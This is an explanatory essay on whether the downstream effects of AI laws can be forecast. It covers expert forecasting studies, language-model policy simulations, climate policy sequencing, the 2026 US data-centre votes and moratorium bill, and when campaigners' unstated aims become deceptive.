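The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years checking experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, and the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his main finding was that experts were overconfident.

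Forecasting still has some value. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, notes that non-experts did even worse than experts, while simple algorithms did better. A later project sponsored by the US intelligence community suggested that organisers can find talented forecasters and help them improve. But most of its questions had clear answers within about a year, and effects on later regulation can take much longer. For example, 29 years passed between the Montreal Protocol and its limits on HFCs.

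Tetlock could also check each forecast by waiting, whereas researchers always have to estimate a downstream effect. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) shows how to do this with plentiful data, using five policy changes to a fact-checking feature on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers used earlier daily data to estimate what activity would have been without each change, and counted a difference of more than 20% as an increase or decrease. They then asked language models and 12 people the same 40 questions. Legislatures produce no such daily data, because a country may adopt an AI licensing law once or never.

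### A panel on European AI rules

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, usually to reach a shared forecast. A policy Delphi is meant to bring out their disagreements instead. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, mostly academics, EU policymakers and staff of think tanks and non-profit groups.

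The experts rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for probability and desirability. For example, 86% thought robust global AI governance by 2030 would be desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. This "desirability-probability gap", as Ojanen and colleagues call it, suggests that the experts were not just predicting what they wanted, though it does not show that their predictions were accurate.

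Ojanen and colleagues did not score the forecasts, and some would be hard to score. Nearly half of the first-round panel thought it unlikely that governments would "severely" restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons in the next few years. The researchers say events have since supported this view. But in June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. Whether that counts against the forecast depends on what "severely" means and whether restricting one model is enough.

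The panel also rated six factors that might help keep the EU's AI Act up to date. Money and staff for enforcement ranked first, with 84% calling them important, and the process of writing technical standards ranked fifth, with 55%. The simplest explanation for the later delay to the Act's high-risk duties is that the standards were late. The ranking was not a failed forecast, because the panel was asked about adapting the Act, not starting it on time. But anyone who used the ranking to guess where problems would start would probably not have picked standards.

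Nobody asked the panel how one measure would change the chance of another, so the study did not test forecasts of downstream effects.

### Simulating the politics of a bill

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions with the public record. Its collection contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents. Given a description of a measure, a model predicts whether it will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose. The tests used measures from 2024 onwards.

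The table shows results for predicting whether measures passed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passed measures predicted correctly and the share of failed measures predicted correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The measure only | 0.80 |
| The measure and the events that led to it | 0.89 |
| Title only (a separate set of US bills) | 0.51–0.55 |

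A measure's jurisdiction was thus more useful for prediction than its contents. Information about earlier events helped, but the best score was only slightly higher than the score for jurisdiction alone. Le and colleagues ran the title-only test because their summaries of most US bills revealed the outcome. Without those clues, the models did little better than chance.

The models were better at judging who would gain or lose. The best general-purpose model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it considered all the groups together, against 0.39 for always giving the more common answer. The score fell to 0.65 when separate AI agents each played one group. In one simulation of the 2022 chip controls, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments over ten rounds, and none changed position.

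Le and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the system on 48 AI governance decisions from 2023 to 2025, replacing names with neutral descriptions. It correctly predicted 77% of them, including 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. It gave a 27% chance to a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which failed, but only a 35% chance to a state law against AI discrimination, which passed. For measures that were still pending or had only partly succeeded, any forecast between 25% and 75% counted as correct, which makes the overall score somewhat generous.

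In another test, the system updated conditions such as public concern about AI as the years passed. It reproduced 15 of 17 decisions from 2022 to 2025. Le and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is good enough for scenario analysis, "not prediction". Seventeen cases are too few to establish much. The runs for 2026 to 2030 each assume some event, such as a cyberattack, without estimating how likely it is, so they can only help a user compare how rules might fare if that event happens.

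The newer system also produces chains of later consequences, but Le and colleagues have not scored them, so they have not tested whether it can predict which measure will follow another.

### Hindsight and the shortage of cases

Language models' training data often covers the events they are supposed to predict. Le and colleagues checked whether models had information about six outcomes from 2023 or later. A version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021 had information about four, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had information about all six.

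One of the chip simulations seems to predict the 2023 rule, but only because an agent used later information. The agent, playing the US government, proposed extending the October 2022 controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia designed in response to those controls. An agent playing American chipmakers then persuaded it to adjust the limits instead of tightening them as the real government did.

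Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether one law led to another. According to the GPS-Bench record for the US CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, the law produced a matching European one within 13 months. But the European Commission had proposed its law in February 2022, six months before President Biden signed the American one. American plans for subsidies may still have influenced Europe, but the order in which the laws took effect is poor evidence of this.

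A fair test needs decisions made after a model's training data end. Le and colleagues found only 19 usable cases, even with the earliest cutoff date they considered, and 18 of those had passed. Failures are scarce because a bill can pass on any day but usually fails only when the legislature's term ends. The researchers have therefore recorded 68 predictions about pending measures, which they plan to check after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

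Even with perfect records, researchers would have few enacted laws to study. Le and colleagues found 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. A forecaster who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 97% of the time without understanding AI politics.

Effects are even harder to measure. Suppose a first measure raises the chance of a second from 10% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 60 countries with the first measure and 60 comparable countries without it. There are fewer than 200 countries, and their governments differ in many other ways.

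### Shocks and people who see the effect coming

The earlier system behind GPS-Bench estimated how likely a government was to require a licence for training advanced models, and how likely it was to require reports of large training runs.

| Assumed situation | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor political issue | 8% | 18% |
| An attack has just hit the power grid | 82% | 82% |
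| Many people blame AI for high unemployment | 72% | 72% |
| The economy is shrinking and AI supports growth | 8% | 72% |
| An election is near | 18% | 62% |

These figures come from language models playing politicians, companies and voters, so they are not measurements, but they illustrate why prediction is difficult. If an attack can raise the chance of a licence from 8% to 82%, a forecaster who understands every mechanism but doesn't foresee the attack will be badly wrong.

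A forecast can also change what people do. Legislators who foresee an unwelcome second step may block the first, which Volokh calls "slippery slope inefficiency." Their forecast is reasonable, but once they block the first step, no one can observe whether the second would have followed.

Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* gives an example from energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build more power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more energy because more is available, which seems to confirm the forecast. Similarly, if companies expect an AI register to lead to licensing, they may prepare for licensing early and then have less reason to oppose it.

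### The Collingridge dilemma

The energy example comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that when a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", because companies and consumers have come to depend on the technology.

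Rules can create the same dilemma. The EU could easily have defined engineered organisms differently in 1990, but nobody could have known then how the definition would affect gene editing. By the time the effect was clear, the definition was hard to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds, from decades of experience, that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest version suggests. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then made manufacturers clean them up. Regulators have done better when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as releasing a known pollutant. They have struggled more when the harm depended on how people and governments responded, or when the technology was hard to define. The article lists AI among the technologies that are hard to define.

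Effects on later regulation are hard to predict because they are political responses, but some of the steps that lead to them are familiar. In October 2022 an analyst could reasonably have predicted that Nvidia would design chips just below the new US export limits, because companies often respond to thresholds this way. It would have been much harder to predict that officials would respond within a year, or that a later president would sell licences.

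Collingridge himself recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better, because some decisions will turn out to be wrong.

### A worked forecast for an incident-reporting duty

A structured forecast can at least make its assumptions visible. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a country has no law on AI incidents. Its legislature is considering a measure (A) that would require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a government office, which would publish summaries. The later measure (B) is a law, adopted within five years, that lets the office order a developer to suspend a model.

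Le and colleagues analyse a very similar duty. They point out that it gives an authority information but no power to act, and recommend adding a power to pause models. This is a reason to consider B, but not evidence that legislators would adopt it. Legislators might just require more reports. Le and colleagues consider that a weak remedy, but it would probably meet less opposition.

The duty would make B more likely mainly through publicity. A report would reveal an incident that the office could not stop, and legislators would decide to give the office the power to stop the next one. But the duty could also make B less likely, because legislators may feel they have dealt with AI safety and move on. The forecast includes both effects.

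| Invented assumption | Without the duty | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the public learns of a serious incident within five years | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of B if the public learns of one | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of B if it does not | 10% | 5% |

The chance of B is then:

without the duty: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

with the duty: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

So the duty raises the chance of a suspension power by 7 percentage points. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

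| Changed assumption | B without the duty | B with the duty | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| The office keeps reports secret, so the public's chance of learning stays at 30% | 19% | 15.5% | −3.5 |
| Legislators trust the office to handle incidents, so the 40% falls to 25% with the duty | 19% | 17% | −2 |
| Incidents are hard to hide, so the public has a 60% chance of learning even without the duty | 28% | 26% | −2 |

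Any one of these changes reverses the effect. Under the original assumptions, the duty makes B more likely only if it raises the chance that the public learns of an incident from 30% to more than 40%. A forecaster should therefore read the bill's publication rules before its other details.

The legislature's decision determines which one of the two forecasts for B can be tested, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether that forecast was accurate. If the country adopts the duty and has no suspension power five years later, that does not show that a forecast of 26% was wrong.

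The mechanism is easier to check if the forecaster writes down the expected signs in advance. If publicity is working as expected, supporters of a suspension power should cite incidents that became public through the reports, and the office should complain that it could not act on them. A bill that only borrows the reporting law's definition of an incident would be weaker evidence. If the same legislators were already proposing a suspension power before the first report, or if they mainly cite a widely televised disaster, the reporting duty probably contributed little.

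## Can these effects be used on purpose, and should they be?

Nobody can reliably predict which AI law will follow another, but some officials and campaigners choose early measures partly for what they might make possible later. Climate researchers have developed this idea furthest. They call it policy sequencing, which means choosing early measures to remove obstacles to stricter ones later.

### Four barriers to a carbon price

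Many economists think the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gases is to charge for every tonne emitted, but in 2016 carbon prices covered only about 13% of global emissions. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) describe four barriers to stricter climate policy. They suggest that governments start with measures that lower these barriers, even if other measures would cut emissions more cheaply. Their examples come from Germany and California.

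**Cost.** In 2000, German solar power needed around €500 per megawatt-hour in support. A law that year guaranteed producers a long-term fixed price, partly so that manufacturers would learn to make cheaper panels. Costs fell steeply, though global markets eventually contributed more to the fall than Germany did. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, then set a target of at least 80% for 2050.

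Companies that lose from climate policy are usually well organised, while the people who benefit are scattered. Germany's renewable energy subsidies gave investors and manufacturers a reason to defend them. Germany also reduced opposition by fully or partly exempting more than 2,100 companies from the charge that paid for the subsidies. In California, renewable energy firms and utilities helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would in effect have repealed the state's climate rules.

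**Institutions.** California gave climate policy to its Air Resources Board, which had regulated smog for decades and already had expert staff. In Germany, the economics ministry tended to favour established energy companies, so in 2002 the environment minister got responsibility for renewable energy moved to the environment ministry.

**Free riding.** A place that cuts emissions pays the costs while everyone shares the benefits, and its factories may move elsewhere. With federal permission, California can set stricter car emission standards than the federal government's, and other states can then adopt them. Federal standards have repeatedly tightened after California's did.

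Only some of these effects were deliberate. German lawmakers explicitly aimed to make renewable energy cheaper, but California did not start regulating smog to prepare for climate policy.

Sequencing can also backfire. The German charge rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, and public criticism led the government to redesign the subsidies. An early measure can also create a group that blocks the next step. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies oppose stricter carbon pricing if it would replace their subsidies.

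### Does a common order show that sequencing works?

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) studies the order in which the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters adopted climate policies. It sorts national policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices. Fifteen of the countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020, and in 12 of them it tended to come after all seven other types. If the order were random, carbon pricing would come last in only about two of the 15.

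The researchers also counted how many combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used, out of a possible 48. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than countries that had not adopted one by then. Countries with more policies also tended to set a higher price, though this result was less robust.

A common order does not prove that the earlier policies caused the later ones. Governments may adopt policies in order of popularity. A government that already plans a carbon price may also adopt other policies to prepare for it, in which case the plan explains both. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. The link also weakened when they accounted for differences between countries, such as income and fossil fuel reserves.

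There are two other reasons for caution. Five of the 15 countries got their carbon price through the same EU scheme, so their decisions were not fully independent. The study also left out Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Poland because the data on their policies were incomplete. They were among the first countries to tax carbon, in the early 1990s, so they would have been a good test of whether other policies have to come first.

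Pahle and colleagues set a higher standard of proof. A researcher would have to show that a barrier existed, that an earlier policy lowered it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard.

### Which of these barriers exist in AI?

| Barrier | In AI | Early measure that might lower it | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Testing models and tracking chips can be expensive or unproven | Public research on audits and verification | Limits on AI cost more as the economy comes to depend on it |
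| Distribution | AI companies are rich and organised | Rules that create work for auditors and security firms | Those firms may defend weak rules that pay them |
| Institutions | Few officials know how to assess a model | Reporting duties and a government testing centre | A later government can redirect the centre |
| Free riding | Developers may move, or foreign rivals may catch up | Agreements with allies and controls on chips | Excluded countries have a reason to make their own chips |

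Institutions are the closest match, because a government can train specialists before it decides how strict to be. Cost is the weakest match, because solar panels became a cheap substitute for coal but AI has no comparable substitute, so limiting it means giving up something increasingly useful. Enforcement can still get cheaper, as it did when Nvidia developed software to check where its chips were.

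Pahle and colleagues suggest that conflicting state rules can push a national government to act. In AI, that conflict became the main argument for federal preemption of state rules. Sequencing may also be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect, because countries adopted carbon prices an average of 5 to 18 years after their other climate policies.

### The November votes on data centres

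Limits on data centres are a current test of whether a measure adopted for one purpose can serve another. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers, which include slightly different measures, count as many as 47.

Many of these measures were narrower than bans, although some headlines described them all as bans. The most common was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which would exclude the largest AI data centres. Some places adopted pauses as short as 180 days. A Kansas community went much further and banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Only another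 public vote can reverse that ban.

Polls and interviews give a fairly consistent picture of voters' reasons, which ballots do not record. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an Ohio pollster who found that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) also describes concern about water and air pollution, especially in Black and Latino communities that already live with heavy industry. Some of these worries are better founded than others. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that press reports cite water most often, although data centres use little compared with factories or farms.

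Few of these reasons concern what AI might do. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% of voters approved a ban. Angela Huffman, who helped organise opposition there, said she does not oppose AI, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

It is unclear how much local opposition slows AI development. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites a count showing that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The first count seems to include projects that stalled for any reason connected with local opposition, while the second seems to include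 only those delayed by bans.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier (2026) argues that campaigns mostly stop speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and the settlement let them build it. Developers can also move, as one did when it withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away.

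The limits could still affect later rules by creating new supporters. The National Law Review points out that existing data centres will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Their owners could therefore come to defend limits that the industry now opposes.

### Who wants to limit data centres in order to slow AI?

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. They said one purpose was to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The draft bill (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

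Sanders deliberately combines this aim with local concerns. When Denver announced a pause on data centres in February, he agreed with its officials about land, water and electricity, but said these were "not the only reasons" for a moratorium. He also cited job losses and the possibility that AI could escape human control (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). Other supporters of a national moratorium have different aims. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary one, mainly to give local and state governments time to protect residents.

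Nat Purser of the consumer group Public Knowledge shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but opposes the bill. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls it a "double-bank shot" that tries to pause AI by regulating buildings to limit computing power. Companies could build abroad, as they did when Singapore stopped approving data centres between 2019 and 2022. Purser wants Congress to address AI risks separately from harm to communities, and points out that Denver's pause was about land and electricity, not advanced AI.

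One reader replied to Purser that the bill could build a coalition by introducing people who worry about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI. Coalitions often work this way, but this one has obvious strains. Understanding AI quotes the labour journalist Brian Merchant, who said Sanders's talk of existential risk was alienating some people on the labour left.

Omaar is harsher in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, accusing the sponsors of choosing the moratorium first and then collecting fears to justify it. Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Even if the accusation is right, the sponsors reasoned weakly but didn't hide their purpose, because they listed all their reasons.

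Campaigners who want to slow AI have a motive to talk about the environment rather than extinction. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* describes an experiment in which Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. The writer Masley, who is concerned about AI risk, argues that people in AI safety should not spread misleading statistics about data centres, and says that as far as he knows they don't.

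### Modest first steps or open demands?

In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Leicht prefers a sequence of modest steps. Governments would first require transparency and safety reporting and protect whistleblowers, then use what they learned to build a market for independent audits, and finally write narrow rules for problems the audits had revealed. Leicht thinks a broad anti-AI coalition would pass a crude national pause without the international treaty that a pause needs, because catastrophic risk would have the weakest lobby of the coalition's concerns.

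Others think modest steps are too small for the danger. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. He spoke at a protest of about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, which Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Its lead organiser, Michaël Trazzi, made a less drastic demand, that each company agree to pause if the others did. Trazzi had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind with a similar demand. Four months after the hunger strike, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support such a pause, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi counts this as a success, but Hassabis might have given the same answer without the hunger strike.

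People who make strong demands often hope for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group changes support for moderates in the same movement. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison and negative if the extreme group discredits the whole movement.

Some evidence supports the positive effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, provides more direct evidence from two experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Reading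 about a group with a radical agenda but ordinary tactics had no such effect.

There is also evidence of harm. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied nonviolent campaigns against governments and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause tended to reduce participation in the nonviolent campaigns.

These results are a poor guide to the data centre bill. The bill makes a radical demand by ordinary means, and that combination had no effect in the experiments. The experiments also measured support for organisations, not for laws.

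Leicht doubts that a positive effect is likely in AI, because no moderates were proposing a gentler version of the pause. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours. But a gentler version did later appear, from people Leicht had not considered. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in which they asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording. The employees did not ask any company to slow down yet, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios attributes the change mainly to startling advances in AI that summer, which would have worried these employees whether or not Sanders had introduced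 a bill.

### When is an unstated purpose deceptive?

Politicians build on earlier laws all the time, and this isn't deceptive if they are honest about each step and the next one needs its own vote. Advocates of sequencing can also be open about it. Eric Biber, who helped develop the climate framework, explains the strategy in Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way*, and Leicht published his three steps too.

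Nor do supporters of a law need to share a motive. Someone who wants lower bills and someone who wants slower AI can both honestly vote for a 25-megawatt cap. Deception begins when someone deliberately gives others a false belief or takes steps to keep them from learning the truth. Suppose a campaigner supports the cap mainly to slow AI:

- The campaigner talks mostly about bills, but sincerely cares about them and tells anyone who asks about the wish to slow AI. This is ordinary persuasion.
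- The campaigner never mentions AI and avoids questions about it, knowing that many supporters would object. Every statement may be true, but the campaign depends on a false impression.
- The campaigner denies wanting to slow AI, or repeats figures about water that are known to be false. This is plainly deception.

The difference matters most when the two aims diverge. If a developer offered to pay for every power grid upgrade and use almost no water, residents who cared only about bills and water might accept. A campaigner who advised them to refuse, without explaining why, would be using them for a purpose they had not agreed to. The aims could easily diverge in this way. In July 2026 a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, which could satisfy many local opponents without slowing AI much.

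A law's text has the same effects whatever its supporters privately want, which is one defence of secrecy. But legislators also rely on supporters to explain what the law is for and which compromises would be acceptable. People disagree about the size of the danger, and secrecy denies them the chance to judge it, which weakens the other defence, that preventing a catastrophe matters more than being candid. Any group convinced of its own cause could also use that defence.

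Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test in 1795, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. Taken literally, this test might rule out some harmless secrets, such as a negotiator's lowest acceptable offer. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok asked instead whether people could justify a deceptive practice in public. Most voters would accept negotiators keeping some things private, but they would be much less likely to accept campaigners hiding what a law is for.

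The sponsors of the moratorium bill announced their aims, so by either test they did nothing wrong by combining them. But presenting November's votes as a public demand to slow AI would be misleading, because most of the known reasons for those votes were local.

### The cost of being found out

Even people who care only about results have reasons to be open about their aims. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* that when a group also wants much broader measures, it can be reasonable to oppose even its minor proposals unless they are clearly very good. If a group were caught hiding its aims, people would have reason to apply this rule to all its later proposals, and perhaps to those of honest allies.

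This can change the calculation. In a hypothetical case, a group wants a modest law now and a strict one later, and the strict law can pass only after the modest one.

| | Open about its aim | Hides its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the modest law passes | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that the strict law follows, if nobody feels deceived | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the strict law follows, if people discover the hidden aim | – | 10% |
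| Chance of discovery before the second vote | – | 50% |
| Overall chance of the strict law | 12% | 10% |

Hiding the aim makes the modest law more likely but the strict one less likely. With these numbers, secrecy helps the strict law only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. Secrets are hard to keep in a campaign with many members, and opponents are already looking for them.

Isaac (2026), for example, claims in *Foreign Cash is Sabotaging American Data Centers* that foreign charities are behind much of the opposition to data centres. Isaac, who campaigns for faster construction, mostly cites general grants to environmental groups, which do not show that donors paid for local campaigns or chose their aims. But such an accusation would do much more damage if someone found a real hidden purpose.

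A law can survive the exposure of the tactics behind it. In 2014, videos emerged in which Jonathan Gruber, an economist who had advised on the Affordable Care Act, said that a lack of transparency had helped to pass it. Opponents used the remarks against the law, and Gruber apologised to Congress, but the law remained in place. By then it had been in force for four years, and millions of people had insurance through it. A campaign that still needs votes for its next step is more vulnerable to this kind of exposure.

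### Making a first step easier to accept

Being open about a later aim can cause the slippery slope inefficiency, in which people reject a useful first step for fear of the next one. Legislators can reduce this fear by limiting what the first law allows.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Ends the law unless legislators renew it | Renewal can become routine |
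| Purpose limit | Restricts how officials may use data or powers | A later law can remove it |
| Legal ceiling | Forbids a specified next step | An ordinary law is only as durable as the votes behind it |

An expiry date means that a law's supporters must win another vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it. In 1994, supporters of a US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons accepted a ten-year limit to help it pass. Congress did not renew the ban, and it ended in 2004. However, an expiry date does not guarantee that a law will end. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks, were due to expire, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

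By contrast, the Sanders bill would keep its moratorium in force until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends it, according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would give supporters leverage to demand other AI rules, but it would make a "pause" hard for sceptics to accept, because it could last indefinitely if Congress deadlocked.

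Purpose limits address function creep. For example, a law creating a register of AI training runs could forbid tax officials from using it. Such limits can fail in a crisis. US law protected the confidentiality of census answers, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau gave the authorities information about Japanese Americans.

The Brady Act of 1993 set a legal ceiling that has lasted much longer. The act required background checks for many gun purchases but forbade the government from using the checking system to create a national gun register, and that ban is still in force more than 30 years later. The National Rifle Association opposed the act despite the ban, so a ceiling may reassure undecided legislators more than committed opponents.

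A constitutional limit is harder to remove than an ordinary law, but legislators can rarely create one for a single bill. Volokh also suggests compromises in which both sides gain something, so that neither builds political momentum from looking like the clear winner.

These safeguards can conflict with sequencing. Pahle and colleagues recommend expiry dates to end some subsidies once a technology is mature, but they also recommend making other early policies hard to repeal. Advocates who want a first law to lead to a second have a reason to resist a ceiling, which those who want only the first law could accept with little loss. Offering a ceiling is therefore a useful but imperfect way to find out what the sponsors of a modest AI law want.
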